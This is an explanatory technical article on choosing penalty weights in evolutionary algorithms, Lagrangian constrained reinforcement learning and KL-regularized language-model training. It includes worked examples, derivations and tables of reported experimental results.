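# Penalty Tuning in Evolutionary Algorithms, Constrained Reinforcement Learning and KL-Regularized Language-Model Training

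## Penalty terms in evolutionary search, constrained reinforcement learning and language-model training

A penalty term is an amount that an optimization method subtracts from a score it is maximizing, or adds to one it is minimizing, to steer the search away from solutions that break a rule. The term grows with the size of the violation. It is multiplied by a penalty weight, which a person or a procedure must choose and which determines how much a solution's score must improve to offset one unit of violation.

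This choice arises in evolutionary algorithms, constrained reinforcement learning and language-model training. An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good design, such as a welded beam, by breeding a population of candidates, with a penalty for beams that would fail under load. Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, by trial and error, with a penalty for collisions. Once a large language model can write, developers often train it further on a reward, from which they subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

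A feasible solution satisfies all the constraints of its problem, and an infeasible one breaks at least one. The constraint violation is the amount by which a solution exceeds a constraint's limit.

### One small problem, three penalties

Suppose the task is to minimize x, for x between 0 and 2, subject to x ≥ 1. The answer is x = 1, the smallest value the constraint allows. The violation is 1 − x when x is below 1 and zero otherwise. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, chapter 17 of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, works through nearly the same problem, without the bounds at 0 and 2.

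A quadratic penalty is proportional to the square of the violation, so the optimizer minimizes x + r(1 − x)² on the infeasible side, where r is the penalty weight. Near the boundary, the penalty is tiny and barely offsets the gain from lowering x. The minimum is where 2r(1 − x) = 1, which gives x = 1 − 1/(2r) for any r above one half. A weight of 5 yields 0.9 and a weight of 50 yields 0.99. Each tenfold increase in r cuts the violation tenfold, but no finite weight removes it.

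The usual remedy is to solve a sequence of problems with growing weights, starting each from the previous solution. However, as the weight r grows, the penalized function's curvature increases across the constraint but not along it, and many gradient-based methods perform poorly on functions of that shape. Too small a weight can make the answer inaccurate or even leave the penalized function with no minimum. In another of the textbook's examples, minimizing −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1, there is no minimum for any r below 5, so the search diverges.

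An absolute-value penalty is proportional to the violation. For x below 1, the function to minimize is then x + r(1 − x), a straight line with slope 1 − r. If r is 0.9, the line rises to the right and the minimum is at x = 0, which violates the constraint as much as the bounds permit. If r is 1.1, the line falls toward the boundary and the minimum is exactly 1. If r is 1, every point from 0 to 1 ties. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact because a finite weight can produce the true solution. Diouane, Gollier and Orban (2024), in *A Nonsmooth Exact Penalty Method for Equality-Constrained Optimization*, note that the user needs to raise the weight only a finite number of times, provided that Lagrange multipliers exist.

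The drawback is the kink at x = 1, where the function has no derivative. The kink is unavoidable because a smooth penalty has zero slope at zero violation, so it cannot counteract an objective that still slopes there. This is also why the quadratic penalty always lets x fall slightly below 1. Kinks cause problems for methods that follow gradients, but they don't affect evolutionary algorithms in the same way because those algorithms compute no gradients.

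The third approach uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight whose correct value is determined by the constrained problem. The function is x + λ(1 − x), and this time the term counts on both sides of the boundary. When x is above 1, the term is negative and lowers the total. The slope is 1 − λ everywhere. For λ below 1 the minimum is x = 0, and for λ above 1 it is x = 2, needlessly far inside the feasible region. Only λ = 1 makes the slope zero, so the multiplier is 1. The multiplier also measures how much the best achievable value changes as the constraint tightens. Tightening the constraint from x ≥ 1 to x ≥ 1.1 would raise that value by 0.1, one unit of objective per unit of constraint. Restating the objective in units a thousand times smaller would make the multiplier 1,000, which is one reason a weight that worked on one problem is a poor guide to the next.

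A multiplier need not be known in advance. For each λ, the lowest value of x + λ(1 − x) over x from 0 to 2 is λ when λ is at most 1, and 2 − λ when it is larger. This minimum is highest at λ = 1, where it equals the true optimum of 1. An algorithm can reach that peak by raising λ while the solution violates the constraint and lowering it while the constraint has slack, a procedure called dual ascent. At λ = 1, however, every x in the range gives the same value, so the correct multiplier alone does not identify the correct solution. With a linear objective like this one, x jumps between 0 and 2 whenever λ crosses 1.

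The absolute penalty becomes exact once its weight exceeds the problem's largest multiplier, which is why its threshold in the example is also 1. At the quadratic penalty's solution, the violation is always large enough to make the penalty's slope, 2r(1 − x), equal 1 as well, whatever the weight r. The augmented Lagrangian method uses this fact by combining a quadratic penalty with a running estimate of the multiplier. With r = 5 and an estimate of λ = 0.8, the minimum moves from 0.9 to 0.98. The method then adds 2r times the remaining violation to its estimate, which gives 0.8 + 10 × 0.02 = 1, the exact multiplier.

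Penalties entered mathematical programming from mechanics. In 1943, Courant's *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations* treated a membrane clamped at its edge as the limit of a free membrane with an elastic restoring force along the edge, as the stiffness of that force tends to infinity. In *The Sequential Unconstrained Minimization Technique for Nonlinear Programing, a Primal-Dual Method*, Fiacco and McCormick built on a proposal by C. W. Carroll and developed the idea of replacing a constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones.

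### Evolutionary algorithms and the penalized fitness f + rφ

An evolutionary algorithm needs a way to represent candidate solutions, a starting population, a function that scores candidates, a rule for choosing parents, and operators that turn parents into altered offspring. *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (Chehouri, Younes and colleagues, 2016) applies a typical genetic algorithm to engineering problems. Each candidate is a list of real numbers, one per design variable. The program draws 100 candidates at random within the permitted ranges, computes the objective and constraints for each, and sorts them. It copies the best candidate unchanged into the next generation. Crossover, here a randomly weighted average of two parents, produces another 94, and mutation, a random alteration, produces the last five. The cycle repeats for up to 500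 generations, or until the best design stops changing.

Nothing in this loop knows about constraints except the sorting step. Chehouri and colleagues sorted by a set of feasibility rules. Most practitioners sort by a penalized score, and Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, give the standard form for a minimization problem:

f(x) + r φ(x)

Here f is the objective, φ measures the constraint violation, and r is the penalty weight. For constraints of the form gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, a common choice for φ is the sum of the squares of max(0, gᵢ(x)). Evolutionary algorithms use both absolute and quadratic penalties, since exponents of 1 and 2 are both common according to Coello Coello's (2002) survey, *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*. These penalties apply only to points outside the feasible region.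 Classical optimization also has interior penalties, which grow without limit as a feasible point approaches the boundary, but these require a feasible starting point, which is itself very hard to find in many of the problems that people give to evolutionary algorithms.

The penalty weight r affects an evolutionary algorithm only if it changes which candidates survive. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) points out that most selection rules use the order of the candidates and ignore the distances between their scores. Under these rules, a change in r has no effect if the order stays the same. In Runarsson and Yao's experiments, for instance, the algorithm ranks 200 candidates, keeps the best 30 and breeds the next 200 from them.

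The earlier problem was to minimize x subject to x ≥ 1. If a population contains candidates at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, a quadratic penalty with coefficient r adds 0.36r, 0.04r and 0 to their respective objective values.

| Weight r | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 |
| 1.25 to about 2.2 | 0.8, 0.4, 1.2 |
| About 2.2 to 10 | 0.8, 1.2, 0.4 |
| Above 10 | 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 |

In the top row, the penalty does not change the order that the objective alone would give. Runarsson and Yao call this under-penalization. In the bottom row, the violation alone decides the order, and the objective no longer separates one infeasible candidate from another, which they call over-penalization. Useful weights lie in between. The limits of that range, 1.25 and 10 here, depend on the three candidates present. Breeding replaces the candidates every generation, so the range changes during the search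 even though the problem stays the same.

A static penalty keeps r constant for the whole run. A dynamic penalty changes r on a preset schedule, usually increasing it over the generations. An adaptive penalty changes r in response to the search, for example based on how many members of the current population are feasible.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, written π, that gives the probability of an agent taking each available action in each situation, or state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to more reward more probable.

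The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for every step. The expected return J_R(π) is the average total reward that the policy collects, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second quantity to every step, a cost, such as 1 for touching an obstacle, and a cost limit d. With J_C(π) for the expected total cost, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as

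maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. Spoor and colleagues set the limit d to 10 or 25 for simulated navigation tasks and to 25 or 400 for tasks with a speed restriction. The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can be feasible even if some individual runs exceed it.

To solve the problem, researchers commonly turn it into the Lagrangian

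J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and look for the policy that maximizes it and the multiplier that minimizes it. The logic is the same as in the one-variable example, with the signs reversed because the return is something to maximize. If a policy overspends, minimizing over λ drives the multiplier up and the policy's value down without limit. If a policy stays under its limit, the minimizing λ is zero and the policy keeps its full return. Some researchers choose the multiplier after the policy, as in that description, and others write the two steps in the opposite order. Both give the same answer in theory, because constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap, a result that *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) takes from Paternain and colleagues.

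For a fixed λ the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on an altered reward: at each step the agent receives R − λC, the reward minus λ times the cost. The limit d drops out, since λd is a constant that no action can affect. An engineer who sets λ by hand has therefore told the agent what a collision costs and has not told it how many collisions are acceptable. The acceptable number enters only when the multiplier responds to it. The common update after each round of training is

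new λ = max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 35 and a step size of 0.01, a multiplier of 0.5 rises to 0.6. If the next policy brings the cost down to 15, the multiplier returns to 0.5. This is dual ascent, with a learning agent in the place of x.

The evolutionary penalty φ is zero for any feasible candidate, but the Lagrangian's J_C(π) − d becomes negative when cost falls below the limit, which rewards the policy for each unit of cost below it. An excessive λ can therefore make the policy safer than the limit requires, just as λ above 1 pushed x to 2. Spoor and colleagues describe the same two failures in robots, where too low a multiplier yields policies that break the limit and too high a multiplier yields overcautious policies with poor returns.

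Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) combine the two kinds of penalty in *CSPO*, keeping the learned multiplier and adding a quadratic penalty that acts only while the policy is over its limit. The effective weight is then λ plus an amount proportional to the current violation, much as in the augmented Lagrangian method. They added the quadratic penalty because the multiplier in dual ascent reacts only after a violation has happened and takes further rounds of training to grow.

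### The KL penalty in language-model training

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt and the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of one. Developers first train the model to imitate text and example answers. They then have it generate responses, score them with a reward, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. This score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. For mathematics or programming, developers can often use a verifiable reward instead, based on a check such as comparing the final answer with a known solution.

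The penalty keeps the model near a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy that is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The objective is

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

in which β, the KL coefficient, is the penalty weight. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, after the two statisticians who introduced it. To compute it, one samples responses from the current policy, takes for each the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the current policy gives it and the probability that the reference gives it, and averages. The result is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

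Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. A new policy that picks the good response 90% of the time raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. Its divergence from the reference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04, and the new policy scores well above the reference. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, and the reference scores higher. The best policy for any given β reweights the reference's probabilities in favor of responses with high reward, using a known formula that *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) writes out.

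*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which captures fluency and what a reasonable response looks like. At β = 0, the objective does not include this starting model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training can then erase what the model knew. The same paper traces the penalized objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s and names Ziegler and colleagues (2019) among those who adopted it for language models.

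Real models have too many possible responses to compute the divergence exactly, so training programs estimate it from sampled tokens. If the current policy gives a sampled token α times the probability that the reference gives it, the simplest estimate is log α, which is correct on average but negative for many individual tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that the most common choice is 1/α + log α − 1, which is also correct on average and never negative. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, puts its estimate directly into the loss function instead of subtracting it from the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the resulting gradients are biased even when the estimate is correct on average, so the program no longer optimizes the objective as written.

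The KL objective has no feasible region because it sets no limit on distance from the reference. It penalizes every departure but rules none out, as long as the reference gives every response some probability. β can be read as the multiplier of an unstated constraint that caps the divergence, but a developer who fixes β learns only afterward what cap it implies.

### How r, λ and β correspond

| Setting | Weight | What it multiplies | When that quantity is zero | Who sets the weight |
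|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithm | r | Constraint violation φ(x) of a single candidate | For every feasible candidate | The user, as a constant or a schedule, or a rule that reads the population |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | λ | Expected cost minus its limit, J_C(π) − d | When the expected cost is exactly at the limit | The user by hand, or dual ascent toward a limit that the user sets |
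| KL-regularized language-model training | β | Divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the reference policy | When the policy equals the reference | The developer, as a training setting |

Evolutionary computation has the longest record of problems with penalty weights. Richardson and colleagues published guidelines for penalties in genetic algorithms in 1989, and three difficulties recur in the later literature.

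The first is that results depend heavily on the weight. Runarsson and Yao call the choice of r "a difficult optimization problem itself".

Search also exploits a penalty that is too weak or that measures the violation badly. Selection depends only on the penalized score, so an infeasible candidate beats a feasible one whenever its advantage in the objective exceeds its penalty.

Finally, a schedule for raising the weight that works on one problem often fails on another, because the useful range of weights depends on the problem and shifts during the run. It is unclear from the formulas alone whether tuning λ and β involves these difficulties too. Dual ascent adjusts λ in response to observed violations, unlike a fixed r. β sets the strength of the penalty on distance from a starting point, and that distance may or may not track the behavior that developers want to prevent.

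## How much the size of a constraint penalty matters

Runarsson and Yao worked out exactly which changes in the penalty weight alter an evolutionary algorithm's ranking of its candidates. Their analysis explains much of what practitioners had already found by trial and error.

### The weight at which two candidates swap places

Take two candidates in a minimization problem, where A has the better (lower) objective value and B has the smaller violation. A ranks ahead as long as

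f_A + r φ_A < f_B + r φ_B.

Collecting the terms in r gives r(φ_A − φ_B) < f_B − f_A, so the two candidates swap places when r reaches

(f_B − f_A) / (φ_A − φ_B).

Runarsson and Yao call this number the pair's critical penalty coefficient, which is A's advantage in the objective per unit of extra violation. The objective decides the comparison if the weight is smaller than this coefficient, and the violation decides it if the weight is larger. When one candidate is better in both objective and violation, the formula gives a negative number and no positive weight can change the order. Two feasible candidates have no critical coefficient because both violations are zero.

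Suppose a population has three candidates. A has an objective of 2 and a penalty term φ of 16, B has 6 and 4, and C, which is feasible, has 10 and 0. The critical coefficient is (6 − 2)/(16 − 4) = 1/3 for A and B, 8/16 = 1/2 for A and C, and 4/4 = 1 for B and C.

| Weight r | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | A, B, C |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | B, A, C |
| 1/2 to 1 | B, C, A |
| Above 1 | C, B, A |

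The ranking changes only for weights between 1/3 and 1. In this generation, a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as 0.3, and a weight of 2 has the same effect as 2 million.

In a larger population, only neighboring pairs need to be checked. As r increases, each candidate's score follows a straight line that starts at f and has slope φ. The first two lines to cross must belong to candidates that are adjacent when sorted by objective, so the lower bound on useful weights is the smallest positive critical coefficient among all such pairs. The last two lines to cross must belong to candidates that are adjacent when sorted by violation, so the upper bound is the largest critical coefficient among those pairs.

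Even inside those bounds, some swaps don't change which candidates survive. An algorithm that keeps the best two of these three candidates keeps A and B for any weight below 1/2, and B and C for any weight above it, so only one of the three swaps affects the selection.

The ranking also depends on how the program measures violations. The penalty terms 16, 4 and 0 are the squares of violations of 4, 2 and 0. Without the squaring, all three pairs would have the same critical coefficient, 2, because the objective improves by 2 for every unit of violation. The useful range would shrink to that single value, below which the objective alone determines the ranking and above which the violation alone does. Squaring penalizes large violations disproportionately, so the moderate violator B can rank first for some weights.

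The bounds also move during a run. Suppose breeding brings the population closer to the boundary on the same problem, and the violations are now 1, 1/2 and 0 with objective values 8, 9 and 10. The bounds become 4/3 and 4. This range does not overlap the earlier one, so no fixed weight balances both populations. The useful weights rose because the squared violation shrinks faster than the objective advantage of violating the constraint as candidates approach the boundary. On a different problem with different units, the bounds can be of any size.

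If the penalty is too small, the population can drift toward the best infeasible point. The harm from too large a penalty is less obvious, because the search usually still returns a feasible solution. Runarsson and Yao point out that a large penalty discourages exploration of infeasible regions, even early in the run. If the feasible region is split into separate pieces, a population that reaches one piece may be unable to reach a better one, because the candidates between them are infeasible.

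### The 1989 guidelines and the minimum penalty rule

In their 1989 guidelines, Richardson and colleagues found that penalties based on the distance from feasibility perform better than those based only on the number of violated constraints, as Michalewicz reports in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods*.

A penalty that counts broken constraints falls only when a violation is eliminated, not when it is reduced. If A and B each break one constraint, they get the same penalty. The denominator of their critical coefficient is then zero, and A beats B at every weight, although B is much closer to being feasible. A ranks first until r reaches 8, when C overtakes it, and B never ranks first.

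Richardson and colleagues also argued against penalties severe enough to keep the algorithm out of forbidden regions altogether, which many users believed were necessary. They reasoned that a genetic algorithm works by combining partial information from the whole population, and that infeasible candidates carry some of that information.

Michalewicz also traces to them the rule that every feasible solution is better than every infeasible one, which seems to conflict with the advice above. Powell and Skolnick later built a method on this rule. The two pieces of advice are partly compatible, because infeasible candidates can rank below all feasible ones and still remain in the population, ranked among themselves. But once feasible candidates are plentiful, selection removes the infeasible ones.

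Evolutionary computation also has a rule of thumb, the minimum penalty rule, which recommends the lowest penalty that still prevents an infeasible solution from being the optimum. With a lower penalty, the search converges to an infeasible solution, and with a much higher one, it can no longer make use of infeasible candidates.

The rule describes a target but gives no method for finding it. In the example, where each unit of violation improves the objective by 2, an absolute-value penalty reaches the target just above r = 2, the threshold at which such a penalty becomes exact in classical optimization. Finding this threshold requires knowing how the objective behaves near the constrained optimum, which the search is supposed to discover. A quadratic penalty never meets the rule exactly because it always leaves some violation (here 1/r), so its users have to decide how much to tolerate.

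### Fixed penalties on test problems

*Genetic Algorithms, Numerical Optimization, and Constraints* (Michalewicz, 1995) compared six ways of handling constraints on five test problems. The problems had 5 to 13 variables, and the feasible region took up at most about 0.5% of the search space. Each method ran ten times on each problem, with a population of 70 and 5,000 generations per run.

One of the six methods, by Homaifar, Lai and Qi, uses static penalties with several levels of violation and higher coefficients for larger violations. It needs 45 settings for a problem with five constraints and four levels. Michalewicz chose coefficients of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. These worked well on two of the problems and poorly on the others, which would have needed different values.

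The worst failure was on the second problem, which is to minimize the sum of three variables and has a true minimum of 7,049. All ten runs returned values between 2,283 and 2,757, and the median solution violated three constraints. Michalewicz explains that the reward for violating them was "too large to resist", and gives the coordinates of an infeasible point with an objective of only 2,100.

Putting those coordinates into the constraint formulas shows that the point violates three constraints by about 0.16, 1.12 and 0.30. The squares of these violations add up to about 1.37. Even at the top coefficient of 1,000, the penalty is only about 1,370, while the point's advantage over the true optimum is 4,949. The critical coefficient for the two points is about 3,600. A coefficient of 1,000 is too small here because these three constraints have values near 1 while the objective is in the thousands.

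Another of the six methods rejected every infeasible candidate, which is equivalent to an infinite weight. On four of the five problems, it produced nothing meaningful unless the initial population was already feasible. Even with a feasible start, it generally performed poorly. On the easiest problem, the other methods came very close to the minimum of −15, but one run of this method stopped at −13.6. On the second problem, only one of its runs got below 8,000.

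Michalewicz found that none of the following alone predicted how hard a problem would be: the number of variables, the number and type of constraints, the type of objective, or the relative size of the feasible region. This suggests that no single one of these features can indicate which penalty to use.

Michalewicz and Schoenauer published a further comparison in 1996. According to *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998), they concluded that a simple static penalty is more robust than the sophisticated alternatives, because each of those worked well on some problems and badly on others. This conclusion is about consistency across problems, and the value of the static weight still matters, as Deb's own experiment shows.

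Deb applied a static quadratic penalty to the design of a welded beam, a problem with four variables and five constraints. The best known design has a cost of 2.38. Deb normalized the constraints, for example by dividing the stress constraint by the maximum permitted stress, so that one weight could serve for all five. He then ran the genetic algorithm 50 times at each weight, with a population of 80 for 500 generations.

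At a penalty weight of 1, 13 of the 50 runs never found a feasible design in about 40,000 evaluations, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. At large weights, every run found a feasible design, but most of the results were more than 50% worse than the best known one. The first feasible design had such an advantage over infeasible competitors that its descendants took over the population, and the search converged near it.

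That second failure depends on how the algorithm searches as well as on the formula f + rφ. A large weight r puts the minimum of the penalized function close to the right answer, but the population settles before it gets there. The weight that represents the constrained problem most accurately can therefore make the search less effective.

### Fixed multipliers in reinforcement learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, the most thorough evidence on fixed weights comes from Spoor and colleagues. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In four, a simple robot moves on a plane and must avoid certain areas or objects. In the other four, a jointed body must run forward as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit.

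For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last. They repeated every setting with ten random seeds, for a total of 2,000 training runs of 35 million steps each. All runs used PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They plotted the average return against the average cost over the last 5% of training.

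The resulting curve estimates the return–cost frontier, the highest return available at each level of cost. Its slope is the extra return that one more unit of permitted cost allows. In principle, a policy that maximizes J_R − λJ_C lies where the slope equals λ, so the shape of the frontier determines the return and cost that each multiplier produces.

The shape of the frontier differed by task. In the task of circling within a safe area, the frontier was steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that. In the button-pressing task, it was nearly straight. On a perfectly straight frontier, all policies tie at a single multiplier, and any other multiplier leads to one of its ends, as in the example with unsquared violations. For the one-legged Hopper, the frontier was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

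The Hopper curve is probably not the true frontier. If an agent randomly picked a low-cost or a high-cost policy at the start of each episode, its averages would fall on the straight line between the two, above the flat stretch. The plots therefore show what PPO found at each multiplier, which may not be the best possible but is what matters to a person tuning one.

Return and cost both fell as the multiplier rose, apart from small increases in return on two tasks. The multiplier at which the cost crossed a given limit varied widely between tasks, and results at the same multiplier varied widely between seeds.

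Spoor and colleagues then used the sweep to choose the best fixed multiplier for two cost limits per task, and trained ten policies with each choice. These are the average costs:

| Task | Cost at the lower limit | Cost at the higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3.9 (limit 10) | 4.8 (limit 25) |
| Goal | 8.5 (limit 10) | 25.5 (limit 25) |
| Button | 11.4 (limit 10) | 14.1 (limit 25) |
| Push | 11.9 (limit 10) | 28.1 (limit 25) |
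| Hopper | 6.3 (limit 25) | 429 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d | 3.0 (limit 25) | 410 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah | 4.8 (limit 25) | 284 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 0.5 (limit 25) | 506 (limit 400) |

Seven of the 16 choices exceeded their limit on average, some only slightly. Other choices used only a fraction of the permitted cost. The worst case was the four-legged Ant at a limit of 25, where the return averaged −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697 across seeds. Policies trained with a learned multiplier on the same task and limit had returns above 3,300.

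Spoor and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to the smoothing they applied to the curves before reading off the multipliers. Variation between seeds is a more serious problem. At a limit of 400, the HalfCheetah policies had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so individual runs may have been far over the limit even though the average was within it. The sweep also takes a lot of computation. Each run uses about 23 processor-core hours, so testing 25 multipliers on one task with ten seeds takes about 5,750.

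*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the usable penalty weight depends on the task, but for a different kind of agent. The policies' parameters stay fixed after training, and each policy adapts to a new task because its input includes the history of its earlier attempts. The weight λ applies only at deployment, when the program multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost, measured in standard deviations of cost in the training data. If one action's predicted cost is one unit higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's falls by a factor of 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 10.

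They tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and recorded the last one before the policy's return fell below 75% of its unpenalized level. That multiplier was 1 in DarkRoom (a grid world with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles), 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. The 75% threshold is arbitrary and neighboring test values differ by a factor of about three, so the gap between 10 and 30 may mean little. The gap between 1 and 30 is harder to dismiss, especially since the costs were already standardized. One likely reason for it is that the multiplier has to outweigh the trained policy's preferences among actions, and standardizing the cost doesn't standardize those preferences.

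In PointGoal and CarGoal, the share of these agents' episodes that went over budget sometimes rose as the multiplier grew. Kwon and colleagues proved that, for a fixed history, a larger λ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. But the prediction covers only one step, and different actions lead to different situations, so an agent can avoid a small cost now and end up where larger ones are unavoidable.

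In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded data. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for this setting that repeatedly picks a multiplier from five candidates between zero and a maximum. They set the maximum to 2, 5 or 10 and trained on eight tasks with three seeds each. The table gives results for the four tasks that require an agent to follow a circular path. Costs are given as multiples of the limit, so any value up to 1 is acceptable.

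| Task | Cost with λ capped at 2, 5, 10 | Reward with λ capped at 2, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DroneCircle | 13.32, 0.23, 0.00 | 0.79, 0.49, 0.37 |
| CarCircle | 8.07, 0.11, 0.00 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.57 |
| BallCircle | 7.20, 0.06, 0.01 | 0.82, 0.62, 0.58 |
| AntCircle | 0.25, 0.00, 0.04 | 0.58, 0.48, 0.41 |

The drone's cost was more than 13 times the limit with a cap of 2 and well under it with a cap of 5. A cap of 10 removed the remaining cost, which was already acceptable, and reduced the reward by another quarter. For AntCircle, a cap of 2 was the best of the three. Across all eight tasks, it was high enough for three and too low for five. Raising the cap also raises most of the other candidate values, so these results reflect generally heavier penalties and not just the addition of one extreme value.

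Chemingui and colleagues also trained the drone with each of the five candidate multipliers held fixed. With a cost limit of 5, the costs from the smallest multiplier to the largest were 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0.00 and 0.00 times the limit. With a limit of 40 and a slightly different set of candidates, two neighboring multipliers produced costs of 1.88 and 0.08 times the limit. A finer set might have included a multiplier between those two, but someone testing only a handful of values could easily miss it.

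### What the two fields share, and what normalization repairs

In both fields, no single weight works everywhere, and a poor choice fails in one of two ways. The drone's results resemble those in the ranking example. Raising the multiplier from zero to the smallest positive value reduced the cost by less than a tenth, so the penalty was almost too weak to matter. The cost was zero at both of the two largest multipliers.

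Very large penalties, however, affect the two methods differently. Once r exceeds its upper bound in an evolutionary algorithm, the ranking depends only on violation, so increasing r further changes nothing. The drone's reward, by contrast, kept falling as λ increased, from 0.47 to 0.39, although no measured cost remained. A gradient method doesn't use a ranking, so every increase in λ changes the update as long as the training data still contain some cost. Excessive penalties can therefore do more damage in reinforcement learning than in rank-based evolution.

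An obvious response is to put the objective and the penalty on a common scale. Deb says the purpose of a penalty parameter is to bring the constraint violation to the same order of magnitude as the objective. Chemingui and colleagues clipped extreme rewards and rescaled the rest, and Kwon and colleagues standardized the costs.

Spoor and colleagues went further and rescaled the gradients, the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to increase return or cost. Their program follows

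(1 − u) ∇J_R − u β_g ∇J_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ),

where β_g is the length of the return gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. (It has nothing to do with the KL coefficient β.) At λ = 1, return and cost push on the policy with equal strength. At λ = 0.1 the push from cost is a tenth as strong, and at λ = 10 it is ten times as strong.

This removes the problem of units. If an engineer records every collision as 1,000 instead of 1, the cost gradient becomes 1,000 times larger, β_g becomes 1,000 times smaller, and training proceeds as before. It also makes the sweep from 0.1 to 10 cover the same range of relative strengths in all eight tasks. The best multiplier still differed from task to task, so units explain only part of the sensitivity.

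Normalization can also change what the multiplier does. With an ordinary fixed λ, training stops where the return gradient and the weighted cost gradient cancel, which can happen at many different multipliers. If the program rescales the gradients to exactly equal length at every step, the weighted cost gradient at λ = 0.5 is always half as long as the return gradient and can never cancel it. Each small step then increases the return, however high the cost has become. Above λ = 1, each small step lowers the cost instead. The multiplier would then act more like a switch at 1 than an adjustable weight. In practice, the gradients are noisy estimates, the program averages the scaling factor over time, and training ends after a set number of steps. That is probably why Spoor and colleagues saw gradual curves instead of a sudden jump.

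Normalization also does not help with the search itself. Deb had normalized all five constraints of the welded-beam problem, and the runs still failed at both small and large penalty weights. When λ is fixed, the cost limit d has no effect on training, and normalization does not change that.

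## The KL coefficient: what it controls and how much it matters

Spoor and colleagues needed 2,000 training runs to map the return and cost that each fixed multiplier produces. For the KL coefficient β, a formula gives the policy that each value leads to if training converges. In practice training is usually stopped earlier, and much of the disagreement over whether β matters comes from the difference between the policy the formula gives and the one training reaches.

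### The policy that each value of β leads to

Take one prompt with a finite list of possible responses. Response i has reward Rᵢ, the reference policy gives it probability qᵢ, and the new policy gives it pᵢ. The objective is

Σ pᵢRᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where the pᵢ must add up to 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier μ for that condition and setting the derivative for each pᵢ to zero gives

Rᵢ − β(log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1) + μ = 0.

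Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(Rᵢ/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of qᵢ exp(Rᵢ/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, proves that this is the only maximum as long as every response has some reference probability. Kaddour's reference is the latest version of the policy and not a frozen model, but the algebra is the same.

Z cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so the new odds are the reference odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose the reference gives a common response 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time, and the rare one has a reward 1 higher.

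| β | Odds multiplied by | Optimal probability of the rare response | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 |
| 0 | no limit | 100% | 4.61 |

Most of the change happens between 0.5 and 0.1. Below 0.1 the policy has almost nowhere left to go.

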